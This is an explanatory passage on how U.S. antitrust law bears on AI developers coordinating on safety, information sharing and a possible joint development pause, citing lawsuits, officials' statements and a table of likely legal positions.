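Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman answered that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before starting. Business Today reported that his policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could work together on safety without one.

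The *Buist* complaint treats Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the law might forbid their plans, and Altman's decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. The first inference seems unfair to Amodei, because a careful company should ask whether its plans are legal.

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, one broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson's phrase "moat-digging" refers to the fear that large companies would combine an exemption with regulation to keep smaller rivals out.

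Former officials from the other party reached a similar conclusion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, as saying that existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

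Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to weigh competition against safety. Another thought the developers' conduct had already shown the need for regulation in advance.

Considering the proposed activities separately resolves part of the disagreement. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Sharing warnings about a flaw in a model is similar, so OpenAI is probably right that it can begin that work now. Mondaq points out that discussions of release dates, training budgets and the pace of development carry much more antitrust risk, and Amodei's caution about those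 is justified.

| Conduct | Likely position under section 1 |
|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Developers warn one another about attacks and flaws | Usually lawful if they share only technical information |
| Developers write shared testing standards | Usually lawful if the process is fair and rivals can take part |
| Developers agree on a waiting period or a limit on capability | Serious risk |
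| Developers jointly ask Congress to require a pause | Generally protected as lobbying |
| Developers obey a pause that a federal statute requires | Lawful, because Congress has made the decision |

A waiver from the administration would give companies only limited protection. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state in a letter that it does not intend to sue, but the letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs and would not have stopped the *Buist* case. Only Congress can create a new exemption.

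Congress has sometimes limited antitrust liability without removing it. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if a court later finds that the project restrained competition. This could help laboratories that want to study alignment together. It would do little for a pause, since the law does not generally protect agreements that stop members from doing other research.

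If section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids a joint pause, the developers cannot enforce the pause against one another, because courts do not uphold contracts that illegally restrain trade. Each developer would still have to check its own model. No antitrust rule requires a company to release a model it believes is too dangerous, so the Act would not excuse a developer that released one.
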